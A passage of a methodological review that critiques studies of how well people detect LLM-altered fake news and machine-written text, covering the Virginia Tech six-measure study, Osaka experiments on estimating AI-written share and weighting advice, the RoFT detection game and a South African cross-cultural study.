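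The Virginia Tech group cited two papers as examples, but neither fits their complaint well, because both tested software. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Disinformation Detection*, tried something close to what the Virginia Tech group wanted. They had GPT-4 answer with a score from 1 to 100 instead of a yes or no, and the share of fakes it missed fell from 13.2% to 4.7% on one set. That set contained only fakes, so GPT-4 may just have become more likely to call any article misleading. Su, Cardie and Nakov (2023), in *Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models*, reported accuracy separately for true and false articles written by people and by machines.

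The complaint does apply to *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?* (Chen and Shu, 2023). The study's ten readers had to label every item "factual" or "nonfactual", so anyone who couldn't tell had to guess.

### The six measures

Two evaluators read 80 fake articles and 10 real ones. An LLM made each fake by altering a real health article from a site such as WebMD in one of eight ways, with ten fakes for each way. The evaluators scored every article between 0 and 1 on each measure, following guidelines meant to keep their scoring consistent.

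| Measure | Question | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Does the article look like real news or fake news? | It looks fake |
| Neutral | Is the tone neutral or emotive? | Neutral, like a professional report |
| Informative | Does the article support its point with concrete cases, such as exact numbers, names, times and places? | It gives concrete cases instead of repeating general claims |
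| Consistent | Do all the key elements support the same theme? | They do |
| Intention | Did the author have a malicious purpose? | More malicious |
| Detail | How much of the content did the author alter? | More of it |

The published scores cover only the fake articles, so "correctness" is a hit rate, the share of fakes correctly identified. "Intention" is perceived intent, and "detail" is the share of the article that was altered. Sun and colleagues intended the six questions together to cover an article's power to deceive, the quality of its writing and its potential impact.

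The models that altered the articles, including GPT-4, are more than three years old. The evaluators' catch rates are therefore out of date, and a current model would probably write more convincing articles. The case for asking more than one question doesn't depend on which model wrote the fakes.

### What the extra scores add

The table numbers the eight groups of fakes from the least often caught to the most often caught.

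| Group | Caught (correctness) | Intent | Altered share | Neutral | Informative | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 28% | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 31% | 0.56 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 34% | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 6 | 38% | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
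| 7 | 44% | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| 8 | 56% | 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.78 |

Groups 3, 4 and 5 show best what a catch rate leaves out. The evaluators caught between 28% and 34% of the articles in each group, so by accuracy alone the three look about equally dangerous. But they judged that 84% of the content in Group 3 was altered, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. A reader fooled by a typical Group 3 article therefore believes a mostly rewritten story, while more than half of a typical Group 4 article is intact.

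The evaluators caught 12.5% of Group 1 and 56% of Group 8, the groups at the two ends of the table, but gave them fairly similar ratings for intent (0.78 and 0.66) and altered share (0.84 and 0.91). Across all eight groups, the catch rate correlates at −0.15 with intent and 0.06 with altered share. How often the evaluators caught a kind of fake therefore gives almost no information about how much of it was false or how malicious it looked.

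Eight groups are very few for a correlation, though. The 95% interval runs from about −0.77 to 0.62 for intent and from −0.67 to 0.73 for altered share, so the data are compatible with a fairly strong link in either direction. Intent and altered share correlate at 0.68, which suggests they overlap. An evaluator who sees that someone rewrote most of an article may assume a worse motive.

Two of the writing measures correlate more closely with the catch rate. The evaluators caught groups less often when their articles held together well (−0.60), which makes sense. They caught groups more often when their articles were more neutral in tone (0.62), the opposite of what most advice on spotting fakes would predict. Neither correlation is statistically significant (p is about 0.1 for each), and the neutrality scores range only from 0.88 to 1.00, so one or two articles could produce the tone result.

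Tone may be a poor clue to whether news is fake. In *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News*, which used true and AI-generated news about South Africa, negative sentiment in the fakes did not seem to make readers sceptical. Readers gave the fakes an average credibility of 3.37 out of 5 and the true articles 3.27.

### What "altered share" measures

Altered share is the most useful addition among the six measures, but it also most needs a definition. For example, an LLM might change the recommended dose from 5 mg to 50 mg in a 600-word article about a medicine, with ten factual claims. An evaluator could reasonably answer close to 0 because one word in 600 changed, 0.1 because one claim in ten changed, or close to 1 because the change is in the only sentence that could hurt anybody. With two evaluators, a group's average could shift a lot if they read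 the question differently.

The researchers ran into this problem themselves in a separate check, in which two evaluators compared 160 altered articles with their originals to confirm that they differed. The evaluators found 23 of them confusing because the changes were real but too minor to alter the theme.

Sun and colleagues also contradict their own table on this point when they write that the high neutral and informative scores mean the LLMs generally kept the original articles' style and "specific details". The evaluators put the altered share at 71% on average, and above two-thirds in six of the eight groups. An article earns a high informative score by containing exact numbers and names, whether original or invented, so the score can't show that the original details were kept.

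Software can estimate how much a text differs from its original without human ratings. Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, counted changes in length, punctuation and layout, and used software to score how close each altered post was in meaning to the original. The average score was 0.86, where 1 is a perfect match. The scores did not predict whether readers recognised a post as AI-altered. That fits the correlation of 0.06 in the Virginia Tech data, although Joos's participants judged who wrote the post, not whether it was true.

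A closeness score also has a weakness, because a program would probably rate the article with the 50 mg dose as almost identical to the original. Researchers could avoid this by listing an article's factual claims before altering it and counting how many the alteration makes false. They could also mark the most important claims.

### Questions asked after the reveal

The evaluators rated intent and altered share only after they knew that an article was fake, with the original beside it, so their ratings don't show what they suspected while reading. In Group 1, they caught 12.5% of the fake articles but later gave the fakes an average intent score of 0.78. If they had sensed that much malice while reading, they would presumably have caught more.

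Asking the evaluators to think back wouldn't have solved this. *A Theory of Ex Post Rationalization* (2021) reviews experiments, starting with Fischhoff's in 1975, in which people who had learned an outcome were too sure that they could have predicted it. Some misremembered their own predictions and believed they had foreseen it. People also make up reasons for their choices afterwards and sincerely believe them. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), which is about using ordinary people to judge whether statements are true, lists hindsight among the biases that can distort their answers.

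Knowing one fact about a text can also change how people rate its other qualities. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) had people and LLMs rate the reasoning in comments on news headlines. Labels saying whether the writer was a human, an AI or both biased people's ratings more than the LLMs'. Labeling an article as fake is much stronger than any of those labels.

The two late measures are still useful for judging how serious a fake is. Comparing it with the original is the right method for that, since nobody can tell from the fake alone which claims were changed. Sun and colleagues did say that they wanted to capture potential impact. The problem is that they present all six measures, including these two, as a way to study how people decide.

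The intent score is hard to interpret even as a description of the fake, because there is nothing to check it against. Correctness has a right answer, and so does altered share once researchers settle on a definition. But the researchers had the fakes made for an experiment, so there was no author whose purpose the evaluators could judge correctly or incorrectly. The scores probably reflect how harmful the changes looked.

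### Unsure readers are still missing

The study was meant to count unsure readers, so the lack of a confidence score is its most surprising gap. Evaluators could give scores between 0 and 1, so one who had no idea could presumably give an article 0.5 for correctness. But the researchers published only averages, which don't show how many evaluators were unsure.

An evaluator who scores all ten fakes in a group 0.5 has the same average as one who scores five of them 0 and five of them 1, even though the first knows that they can't tell and the second is certain every time but wrong half the time. Likewise, Group 1's average of 12.5% could mean that the evaluators confidently identified one fake in eight, or that they were unsure about one in four and confidently identified none.

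Publishing the individual scores would have fixed part of this. Asking evaluators separately how confident they were would have fixed more, because a score of 0.5 can also mean "partly true". Researchers can't assume that more accurate evaluators are more confident, since Meng and colleagues found no such link among people judging product reviews.

### Ten real articles and no false alarm rate

Sun and colleagues included ten real articles but don't report a false alarm rate, so the paper doesn't show whether the evaluators did better than guessing. Averaged over the eight groups, the evaluators caught about 34% of the fakes. If they also called 34% of the real articles fake, they were guessing. If they called only 10% of the real ones fake, their d′ was about 0.86, higher than the roughly 0.6 implied by the European survey.

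The paper gives enough information to work this out for software. The researchers also tested eight detection programs on their full dataset, which has about 1,800 fakes, some written by people, and 1,360 real articles. FN-BERT, a program that its developer had trained on other fake news, caught 99.4% of the fakes, but only 57.6% of the articles it flagged were fake. If the test set had the same mix as the full dataset, FN-BERT also flagged about 98% of the real articles, so it called nearly everything fake. ChatGPT 3.5 caught 41% of the fakes and, by the same calculation, wrongly flagged about 16% of the real articles, which gives a d′ of about 0.75.

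If hit rate were the only measure, FN-BERT would look like the best of the eight detectors, and readers couldn't tell whether the evaluators did better or worse than ChatGPT 3.5.

Publishing the evaluators' scores for the ten real articles would still have left wide uncertainty about how well they could tell fake from real. If they had called real articles fake in 2 of 20 ratings, the 95% interval for that rate would run from about 3% to 30%, which puts d′ anywhere from 1.5 down to 0.1, even before allowing for uncertainty in the hit rate. Also, 80 of the 90 articles were fake, so a person who called everything fake would have scored 89%. The evaluators plainly didn't do that, since their accuracy was only about 41% even if they recognised every real article.

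### Two evaluators, twenty judgements

Each group's score comes from 20 judgements, made by two evaluators on ten articles. With so few judgements, a score of 12.5% has a 95% interval of roughly 4% to 33%, and Group 8's 56% has one of roughly 35% to 75%. Most of the groups with scores in between can't be told apart.

There may have been even fewer judgements. Judging by the averages, the evaluators seem to have scored in half-point steps. Twenty such scores can produce only 11 of the 48 published averages, while 16 can produce 41. According to the paper, each average covers 10 articles and 2 people, so either some scores are missing or the evaluators used a different scale. With 16 judgements, the interval for Group 1 widens to about 4% to 36%.

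A rough test of whether the eight catch rates differ by more than chance gives a p-value of about 0.15 with 20 judgements per group and 0.29 with 16. The test treats every score as an independent yes or no, which isn't quite right for half-points, but it suggests that chance could account for much of the spread in the table.

These intervals also account only for chance variation in the articles and answers, not for the possibility that the two evaluators were unusual. Chen and Shu's results show how much the choice of evaluators can matter. Their ten readers each judged the same 100 false news items written by people. The best reader caught 56% and the worst 29%, and the average for a pair of readers ranged from 32% to 51%.

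The reader who caught 56% also had the highest score on five of the seven sets of ChatGPT-written items. That reader may have been unusually perceptive, or may have been suspicious of everything, which would also have produced a high score because every item was false. Either way, a pair of evaluators that included this reader would have made the fakes look easier to catch.

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they could have used more evaluators but consider their results sufficient, citing an analysis of variance for differences between groups of fakes (F = 2.35, p = 0.04). However, they pooled the human scores with the software detectors' accuracy figures, so the analysis doesn't show that people found some groups harder to catch than others. A large difference between groups in the software's results could produce a significant p-value even if the evaluators had guessed throughout.

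The pooling also mixes scores whose high values mean opposite things. A convincing fake gets a low correctness score, but the researchers treat high neutral, informative and consistent scores as signs of a good fake. If all six human scores went into the test, their average with detector accuracy has no clear meaning.

The follow-up comparisons cover seven of the eight groups, and their listed differences and intervals imply an F of about 9, not 2.35, so the two sets of results can't come from the same analysis of the same data. Neither is needed to assess human judgement. The evaluators' scores on their own give weak evidence of differences in the catch rate.

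### A design that would answer the question

The Virginia Tech researchers asked sensible questions, but they asked some of them too late, put them to too few people, and did not publish the answers for real articles. An improved study would keep nearly all the questions but change their order.

| When | Question | What researchers learn |
|---|---|---|
| Part 1, nothing revealed | Is the article's main claim true or false, or can't you tell? | Hit rate, false alarm rate, d′ and response bias |
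| Part 1, straight after the verdict | How likely is your verdict to be right, from 50% to 100%? | Calibration and resolution |
| Part 1, nothing revealed | How neutral, informative and consistent is it? Did the author mean harm? | What readers noticed, in real and fake articles alike |
| Part 2, nothing revealed | How much of the article did somebody alter? | Suspected altered share |
| Part 2, nothing revealed | Did a person or a machine write it? | Source judgement |
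| Part 3, with the original alongside | How much of it did somebody alter, and how harmful are the changes? | How serious the fake is |

Readers would answer the questions in Parts 1 and 2 about equal numbers of real and fake articles. This matters a great deal for suspected altered share, because the right answer for a real article is zero. A reader who thinks 40% of a fake was altered has detected something only if the same reader gives lower estimates for real articles. In experiments in Osaka, readers made a similar estimate before any reveal, of how much of an article a machine wrote. Other researchers have asked readers to infer intent from unlabelled news.

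The question about alteration has to wait for Part 2 because someone who has just estimated how much of one article was altered will read the next with more suspicion. For the same reason, readers should see the answers only after they have judged every article. Feedback during the task made the Czech participants more accurate, which is useful in a training course but would distort a measurement of what readers can do unaided.

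Joos and colleagues, at the University of Zurich, used much of this order in an experiment with 214 people. They had two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's small Gemma 3, alter six LinkedIn posts from before 2020. Each participant saw four unlabelled posts, one original and three altered, and rated how trustworthy and transparent each one seemed. To keep suspicion about authorship from affecting these ratings, the researchers waited until afterwards to show the posts again and ask whether a human had written each one without AI. They also separated "don't know" from the neutral midpoint in the first ratings, since having a neutral opinion isn't the same as being unable to judge.

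Participants rated altered and original posts almost the same for trustworthiness (a difference of 0.016 on a five-point scale) and transparency (0.013). The intervals rule out differences of more than about 0.14. Because the participants had not yet considered who wrote the posts, these ratings show how they judged the posts in ordinary reading.

The authorship answers show why separate results for each kind of item matter. Participants were right in 49% of their judgements, wrong in 38% and answered "don't know" in 13%, which Joos and colleagues describe as near chance. But three-quarters of the posts were altered, and participants tended to assume that a human had written them, which lowered their score. Among those who gave a definite answer, 50% called the altered posts AI-altered and 25% said the same of the originals, which gives a d′ of about 0.7. With equal numbers of each kind,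 about 63% of their definite answers would have been right. Readers can check this because the researchers published the counts for both kinds of post.

Other studies offer methods that the repaired design could use. Loth and colleagues had already put truth and authorship on separate sliders and collected both ratings before revealing anything. In *Is Explanation the Cure?* (2023), participants rated four true and four false claims before seeing any explanation, and said whether they had come across each claim before. The repaired design would also benefit from asking about familiarity, since readers who remember the original health article could spot the altered version from memory. *Exploring Lightweight Interventions at Posting Time to Reduce the Sharing of Misinformation* (2021) offers a tested list of reasons that readers can tick, ranging from knowing something that contradicts the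 claim, to finding it implausible, to "Don't know". Readers would have to tick them in Part 1, before the rest of the study could influence their reasons.

A long list of questions tires readers, and a question about harmful intent may make them more suspicious. As with confidence ratings, researchers could check for this by asking only half of the readers the extra questions and comparing the two halves' false alarm rates.

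The repaired design would also need far more than two people. Estimating the catch rate for one group of fakes to within about 10 percentage points takes roughly 96 independent judgements, nearly five times as many as in the Virginia Tech study. Eight groups of fakes and an equal number of real articles would take about 1,540 judgements, or 77 readers judging 20 articles each. Answers from the same reader aren't independent, so the real number would be higher. Joos and colleagues concluded from simulations before their experiment that they needed 190 to 220 participants to detect a small difference in ratings.

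The number of articles matters as much. In the Zurich experiment, which of the six posts a participant saw explained far more of the variation in ratings than whether an AI had altered it. The researchers declined to generalise from so few posts, though their statistical model did allow for differences between posts as well as between participants. With ten articles per group, one implausible story could shift a group's catch rate by ten points, and with more readers, the study would only measure that story's effect more precisely.

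## The Osaka experiments: estimating how much of an article a machine wrote

A reader who has to answer "human" or "machine" can't say that an article is a mix of the two. In *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, Fu and Hanaki (2024, last revised February 2026) instead asked students in Osaka to estimate the AI-written share, the proportion of an article's characters that a model wrote. A companion experiment uses the same measure.

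The researchers score each answer by its error, the difference in percentage points between the reader's estimate and the share a machine actually wrote. Suppose a machine wrote 60% of an article. Readers who estimate 55% and 90% miss by 5 and 30 points, but both would be right in a yes-or-no test that counts anything over half as "AI". A reader who estimates 45% would be wrong in that test, despite missing by only 15 points.

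Fu and Hanaki convert the error into an "accuracy" by dividing it by 100 and subtracting the result from 1. So an accuracy of 0.70 in their papers means that students' estimates were off by 30 points on average, not that they judged 70% of the articles correctly.

### Machine-written text and false text

The AI-written share measures how much of an article a machine wrote, not how accurate the article is. Suppose an LLM adds a sentence to a reporter's accurate nine-sentence story about a bridge, falsely saying that the bridge failed its inspection. The share is about 10%, but the point most readers will remember is the false one. The AI-written share also differs from the altered share, which the Virginia Tech evaluators judged by comparing the fake with the original article.

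The Osaka instructions blurred this distinction. Students had to rate each article's "authenticity", and the researchers called the human-written part "real news" and the machine-written part "fake news". They defined authenticity as the human-written share, and students had to pass a quiz on the definition before starting, but some may still have rated how believable the story was.

This was easy to do because the model was a Japanese version of GPT-2, and much of what it wrote was absurd. In one article about the ivory trade, the president of East Timor decides not to join the Anglo-Japanese Alliance, which ended in 1923. A student who notices this error can infer that a machine wrote the passage, but would not have that clue if the model wrote accurately or invented plausible facts.

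### How far off the students were

The experiment had 220 participants, 87 in 2023 and 2024 and 133 in 2025. All were native Japanese speakers studying at the University of Osaka, and they worked in a laboratory without phones or internet access. Each read the same 30 news items, which were 309 to 462 characters long. Ten came from the Japanese edition of Wikinews, a news site written by volunteers, and GPT-2 wrote ten. The other ten began with human-written text and ended with text by GPT-2.

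Students first used a slider to estimate what percentage of each item a human had written. Their estimates were off by about 30 points on average. Someone who answered 50 every time would have been off by 39.7, so reading the articles helped somewhat.

The advantage over a fixed answer came entirely from the unmixed articles. The students' errors below are approximate because they come from the paper's regression for all 220 students.

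| Articles | Students' average error | Error from always answering 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely human or entirely GPT-2 | About 31 | 50 |
| Mixed | About 28 | About 19 |
| All 30 | About 30 | 39.7 |

When the true share is 0% or 100%, a reader can miss in only one direction, so the average error also gives the average estimate. On average, students thought a machine had written about 31% of each human article and 69% of each GPT-2 article. They could tell the two kinds apart fairly well, but a yes-or-no question would have shown that too. On the mixed articles, where estimating a proportion should be most useful, they did worse than if they had left the slider in the middle.

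The students' first estimates improved by about 0.3 points per article, or roughly 9 points over the session, which Fu and Hanaki interpret as learning. But everyone read the articles in the same order. If the later ones were easier, the errors would have shrunk without any learning. Shuffling the order for each student would have separated the two explanations.

### Advice from GPT-4, other students and linguists

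After each first estimate, students saw somebody else's estimate for the same article and could revise their own. Depending on the group, it came from OpenAI's GPT-4, another student in the same session, a student from an earlier session, or one of 11 university linguists. Fu and Hanaki measured how far students moved towards it with a standard formula:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

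If a student first says 40, sees 80 and settles on 60, the weight is 20 ÷ 40, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means the student ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely.

| Source of advice | First error | Error of the advice | Weight of advice | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2023–24 | 29.7 | 27.9 | 0.59 | 26.6 |
| Student in the same session, 2023–24 | 28.7 | 28.1 | 0.33 | 27.3 |
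| GPT-4, 2025 | 31.3 | 27.8 | 0.51 | 28.1 |
| Student from an earlier session, 2025 | 30.1 | 28.4 | 0.32 | 28.0 |
| Linguist, 2025 | 30.2 | 30.8 | 0.55 | 27.3 |

In the 2023–24 sessions, GPT-4's advice reduced the error by 3.1 points and other students' advice by 1.4. Fu and Hanaki attribute the difference mainly to the quality of GPT-4's advice, but its estimates were only 0.2 points closer to the truth than the students'. In their regression, the GPT-4 group still improved by 1.7 points more with advice quality held constant, which is almost the whole difference.

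A better explanation is that students moved further towards GPT-4's answers than towards each other's. A second opinion helps even when it is no more accurate than one's own, because the two errors partly cancel out. If the true share is 50% and two people say 30% and 80%, their average is off by only 5 points. When two estimates are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, the best weight for each is 0.5. Students gave each other's estimates a weight of about 0.33, which was probably too low to get the full benefit.

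The linguists' estimates were slightly worse than the students' own first attempts, yet students who gave them a weight of 0.55 improved by 2.9 points. The comparison isn't a fair test of the linguists' skill, because the researchers paid only the students for accuracy. But it shows that students trusted the title of expert without any evidence that the advice was good.

The weight of advice measures how much people rely on a source, not whether they are wise to rely on it. It is also unstable when the advice is close to the first estimate. Someone who first estimates 50, sees advice of 51 and then changes to 60 has a weight of 10. When the advice equals the first estimate, the weight is undefined, which happened in 291 of the 6,600 cases.

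An average also may not show differences in how people use advice. When students changed an answer after seeing GPT-4's estimate in 2023–24, they matched its number exactly 18% of the time, compared with 4% when the estimate came from another student in the same session.

### Paying for a detector

*Paying AI to Detect AI* (Fu and Hanaki, 2025) measured this trust in money and added a stronger model. In January 2025, 158 students at the University of Osaka and Kansai University each estimated the AI-written share of 22 articles of about 400 characters. Eighteen of these were shorter human-written articles that a model had extended to that length. Half the students saw versions extended by GPT-2, and the other half saw the same human-written openings extended by GPT-4o. Each set also had two entirely human articles and two entirely machine-written ones.

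Students had 30 seconds to read an article before making a first estimate of how much of it AI had written. They then had up to two minutes to reread it, alone or with help they had bought, before making a final estimate. Some could buy access to a detector, which was GPT-4o instructed to estimate the AI-written share. Others could buy a chat with another student.

To measure how much students valued the help, the researchers asked for the most they would pay per article, up to 500 yen. A computer then drew a random price for each article. Students who bid at least that price got the help and paid the price drawn, not their bid. If an odd number qualified, one student chosen at random missed out. Students did best to bid exactly what the help was worth to them, because a lower bid could make them miss a price they would have accepted and a higher one could make them overpay. They bid once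 before the first 11 articles and again before the last 11.

| Articles | Help on sale | First error | Final error | First bid (yen) | Second bid (yen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extended by GPT-2 | Detector | 27.5 | 23.7 | 202 | 213 |
| Extended by GPT-2 | Another student | 27.9 | 24.1 | 87 | 76 |
| Extended by GPT-4o | Detector | 32.6 | 32.3 | 207 | 244 |
| Extended by GPT-4o | Another student | 31.2 | 30.0 | 110 | 92 |

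Someone who always answered 50 would have missed by 27.5 points. With GPT-2's articles, students matched this on their first attempt and beat it after rereading. With GPT-4o's, they did worse than the fixed answer both times. They may still have had some ability, because someone who set the slider at random would have missed by about 35 points. Their errors grew with GPT-4o's share of the article, so they were often mistaking its text for a person's.

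The error for GPT-2 articles was about 28 points here, compared with 30 in the advice experiment, but the students weren't better judges. Most of these articles were mixed, so always answering 50 would have come much closer to the truth than in the advice experiment. Errors from different experiments can be compared only alongside the error that a fixed answer would produce on the same articles. Yes-or-no tests have a similar problem with base rates.

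Students bid about two to three times as much for the detector as for another student's help, but it didn't help them more. Averaged over all the articles, the final error was 0.9 points larger in the detector groups, with a 95% interval from about 1 point smaller to 3 points larger. That average includes many articles that students reread alone, since a bid of 200 yen would buy help with at most about two in five articles. On the articles where students did get help, those using the detector were off by about 3 points more than those talking to another student, though this difference could be due to chance.

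Fu and Hanaki also ran the detector on its own, 25 times per article. It was more accurate than the students' first estimates on GPT-2's text but less accurate on GPT-4o's. The students overestimated how well GPT-4o would recognise its own writing, and they bid no less for it on the articles where it did badly. Halfway through, the researchers showed them how much they had improved with and without help. Students offered the detector were then more likely to raise their bids than those offered a chat.

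Fu and Hanaki also conclude that getting help reduced improvement compared with rereading alone. This result depends on their measuring improvement as a proportion of the first error. A student who removes the whole error scores 1, but one who goes from a 2-point error to a 12-point error scores −5, so a few students who spoiled good first estimates can dominate the average. When the researchers used the final error instead, getting help made almost no difference, so the help was probably useless rather than harmful, apart from its cost. After allowing for the average price paid, students could expect to earn 32 to 152 yen less on articles where they got help, depending on the group. All but the smallest of these losses were statistically significant.

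### Four reasons for asking for a proportion

In both papers, Fu and Hanaki give four reasons for asking people to estimate a proportion instead of answering yes or no. One is that a proportion gives more detail and still covers the yes-or-no judgement, since articles can be 0% or 100% machine-written. The estimates of 55% and 90% in the earlier example show the benefit. However, the average error loses some of this detail because it treats overestimates and underestimates alike, just as accuracy combines missed fakes with doubted real news. Publishing the average estimate for each true share would fix this by showing, for example, how much machine writing people suspect in articles that contain none.

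The Osaka researchers also argue that as models improve, people can't reliably give a yes-or-no answer, and that a proportion better captures their uncertainty. But an answer of 50 is ambiguous, as a score of 0.5 was in the Virginia Tech study. It can mean that the reader thinks a machine wrote half the article or that the reader has no idea.

The payment rule in the advice experiment encouraged students to let doubt about who wrote an article affect their estimates of how much a machine wrote. For one randomly chosen answer, the researchers paid 2,300 yen minus 0.3 yen times the square of the error, with a minimum of zero. Suppose a student is sure that an article was written entirely by a person or entirely by a machine, but can't tell which. Answering 0 or 100 earns 2,300 yen half the time and nothing the other half, an average of 1,150. Answering 50 earns 1,550 every time, even though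 the student knows that 50 is wrong.

Their third argument is that mixed articles are realistic, since people often edit machine-written text or have a machine extend their own. This is a good reason to include them, and Pangram's results suggest that some newspaper articles are mixed. But in the Osaka articles, the human part always came first, followed by a single block of machine text. If an editor instead changes a few words in every sentence of a machine's draft, researchers must decide who "wrote" each sentence before they can count its characters.

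Fu and Hanaki point out that AI detectors give continuous scores or estimated proportions, so people's estimates can be compared with theirs. But a detector's score of 80% may mean that the whole text is probably machine-written, not that a machine wrote 80% of it. Their advice experiment had a similar mismatch. The students estimated how much of each article a machine wrote, but the researchers asked GPT-4 how "real" the article was, from "totally fake" to "totally real", without mentioning authorship. GPT-4 may therefore have rated whether the news was true. In the payment experiment, the researchers corrected this by telling the detector to estimate the proportion of AI-generated content.

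### Finding the sentence where a machine takes over

A share doesn't show which part of an article a reader suspects. If a machine wrote the last 60% and a reader suspects the first 60%, the error is zero. The Osaka students knew that the human part came first, so they were unlikely to make this mistake, but readers could make it with articles that mix human and machine text more freely.

Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues (2022), in *Real or Fake Text?*, tested whether people could find the point where a text changes from human to machine writing. Their online game shows a ten-sentence passage one sentence at a time. The first sentence is always human-written. At some point a language model may take over and write all the remaining sentences. After each new sentence, the player decides whether a person or a machine wrote it. When the player answers "machine", the round ends and the game reveals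 who wrote each sentence.

Players earn 5 points for picking the first machine-written sentence and lose one point for each sentence they are late. If a machine takes over at sentence 5, picking sentence 5 earns 5 points, sentence 7 earns 3 and sentence 10 earns nothing. Picking sentence 4 also earns nothing, because a person wrote it. *RoFT* (Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues, 2020), which describes a pilot of the game, explains that counting only exact answers would give no credit to players who recognized machine text a little late.

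In the pilot, paid online workers read news articles continued by GROVER, a model built to generate news. They identified the exact sentence where GROVER's text began in 15.8% of rounds and were about two sentences late on average. In an article of ten equally long sentences, being two sentences late would mean underestimating the AI-written share by about 20 percentage points.

The players in the main study were students on an artificial intelligence course at the University of Pennsylvania. They read news articles, recipes, stories and presidential speeches that older models, mostly versions of GPT-2, had continued. Dugan and colleagues analysed 21,646 rounds after removing suspicious answers.

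| Measure | Players | Guessing at random |
|---|---|---|
| Found the exact sentence | 23.4% | 10% |
| Average points per round | 2.08 | 1.31 |

Players clearly did better than random guessing, but a player can also beat random guessing without reading. Some students noticed that they could earn points by always choosing the last sentence. A machine was equally likely to take over at any sentence from the second to the tenth, and one passage in ten had no machine text, so always choosing the last sentence would earn an average of 1.5 points. The researchers removed the rounds of players who seemed to be doing this, but 1.5 is still the fairer score to compare with 2.08, just as a fixed answer of 50 is the fairer comparison in Osaka.

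A score of 5 is not a realistic upper limit either. As a check, the researchers included some passages that switched to a different news article partway through. They expected these to be very easy, but players averaged only 2.75 points. Some players may have waited for more evidence, since they could still earn points by answering late but not by answering early.

In rounds with at least one machine-written sentence, players picked a machine-written one 72.3% of the time. This resembles a hit rate, but players can raise it by waiting, because later sentences in a passage are more likely to be machine-written. Interpreting it also requires a false alarm rate, which is how often players picked a sentence in passages written entirely by a person.

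One group of players scored higher as they played more rounds (a correlation of 0.42). They had a detailed guide to spotting generated text and got extra course credit in proportion to their points. Another group, with basic instructions and a fixed amount of credit, didn't improve (−0.06). Because the first group had both the guide and the incentive, the comparison can't separate their effects. In the exit survey, having read the guide was the best predictor of a high score, though more motivated students may also have been more likely to read it.

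## The reasons readers give and the intent they infer

Players in a detection game who pick the sentence where they think a machine took over the writing may have noticed a repeated phrase or a factual error, or may have guessed, and the same pick gets the same score either way. To learn how readers decide, some researchers have asked them to explain their answers, and others have asked what they think the writer meant.

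### Local knowledge and style in South Africa

*A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News* reports a study in which 89 people, most aged 18 to 24, judged 20 short articles about South Africa. Fifty-six participants were South African, and 33 came from other countries, including Germany, Zimbabwe and Brazil. Ten of the articles were true and came from reputable South African outlets, and the other ten were versions of them altered by GPT-4o. Participants rated each article from 1 ("definitely fake news") to 5 ("definitely true news"), then ticked the features that had influenced them.

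The researchers scored each rating by its distance from the correct answer, which was 5 for a true article and 1 for a fake one. The average ratings below are calculated from those distances.

| | South Africans | Others | Answering 3 every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating of true articles | 3.41 | 2.92 | 3 |
| Average rating of fakes | 3.49 | 3.19 | 3 |
| Average distance, true articles | 1.59 | 2.08 | 2 |
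| Average distance, fakes | 2.49 | 2.19 | 2 |
| Average distance, all articles | 2.04 | 2.13 | 2 |

South Africans did better than the others on true articles and worse on fakes. The researchers attribute both differences to South Africans' greater trust in news, which is a difference in response bias. Neither group showed any sensitivity, since both rated the fakes slightly higher than the true articles. Someone who chose 3 every time would have done better than either group.

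The two groups had similar overall scores but gave different reasons. The table shows how often (in per cent) they cited each of six of the 11 listed features when they were right and when they were wrong.

| Reason | South Africans, right | South Africans, wrong | Others, right | Others, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal knowledge of the topic | 15.5 | 15.5 | 6.2 | 4.8 |
| Fit with known facts | 11.0 | 14.5 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
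| Writing quality and style | 13.5 | 15.5 | 22.1 | 26.9 |
| Logic and plausibility | 9.4 | 10.3 | 20.0 | 11.7 |
| Specific details | 19.4 | 17.4 | 17.2 | 17.9 |
| Checking other news | 14.5 | 12.9 | 5.5 | 4.1 |

South African readers relied more on what they knew, and the other readers more on the article's style. Neither approach worked, since South Africans cited personal knowledge exactly as often when they were wrong as when they were right, and the others cited style more often when they were wrong. Logic appears to have helped the others, but with 11 reasons and two groups, one gap of that size could be due to chance.

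Local knowledge probably failed to help because GPT-4o made the fakes by altering true articles. One true article reported that a provincial police commissioner had accused the police minister of links to a criminal syndicate. The fake kept the accusation and added unnamed insiders who attributed it to a grudge over a missed promotion. A South African who had followed the story would recognise nearly all of the fake and have little way of knowing that the insiders were invented. This would also explain why people who read South African news more often made fewer mistakes on true articles but more on fakes.

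Readers with the same accuracy score can therefore need different help. Advice to distrust smooth prose would be of little use to a reader who goes by familiar names and events, and who needs to learn instead that a fake story can be mostly true.

### Experienced chatbot users and what they notice

Some readers give sound reasons for their judgments, at least about who wrote an article. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid nine freelancers to label articles as human-written or AI-generated. For each article, they rated their confidence from 1 to 5, highlighted the passages that influenced them and explained their decision in a paragraph. Nobody trained them or told them which answers were wrong.

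The human-written articles came from eight American publications, including *The New York Times* and *Scientific American*. The researchers gave an LLM each article's title, subtitle, publication and length, and had it write a counterpart. Four of the freelancers never used LLMs or used them only for tasks other than writing. The other five, whom the researchers call experts, often used them for writing and editing. All nine judged the first 60 articles, half of which GPT-4o had written.

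| | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|
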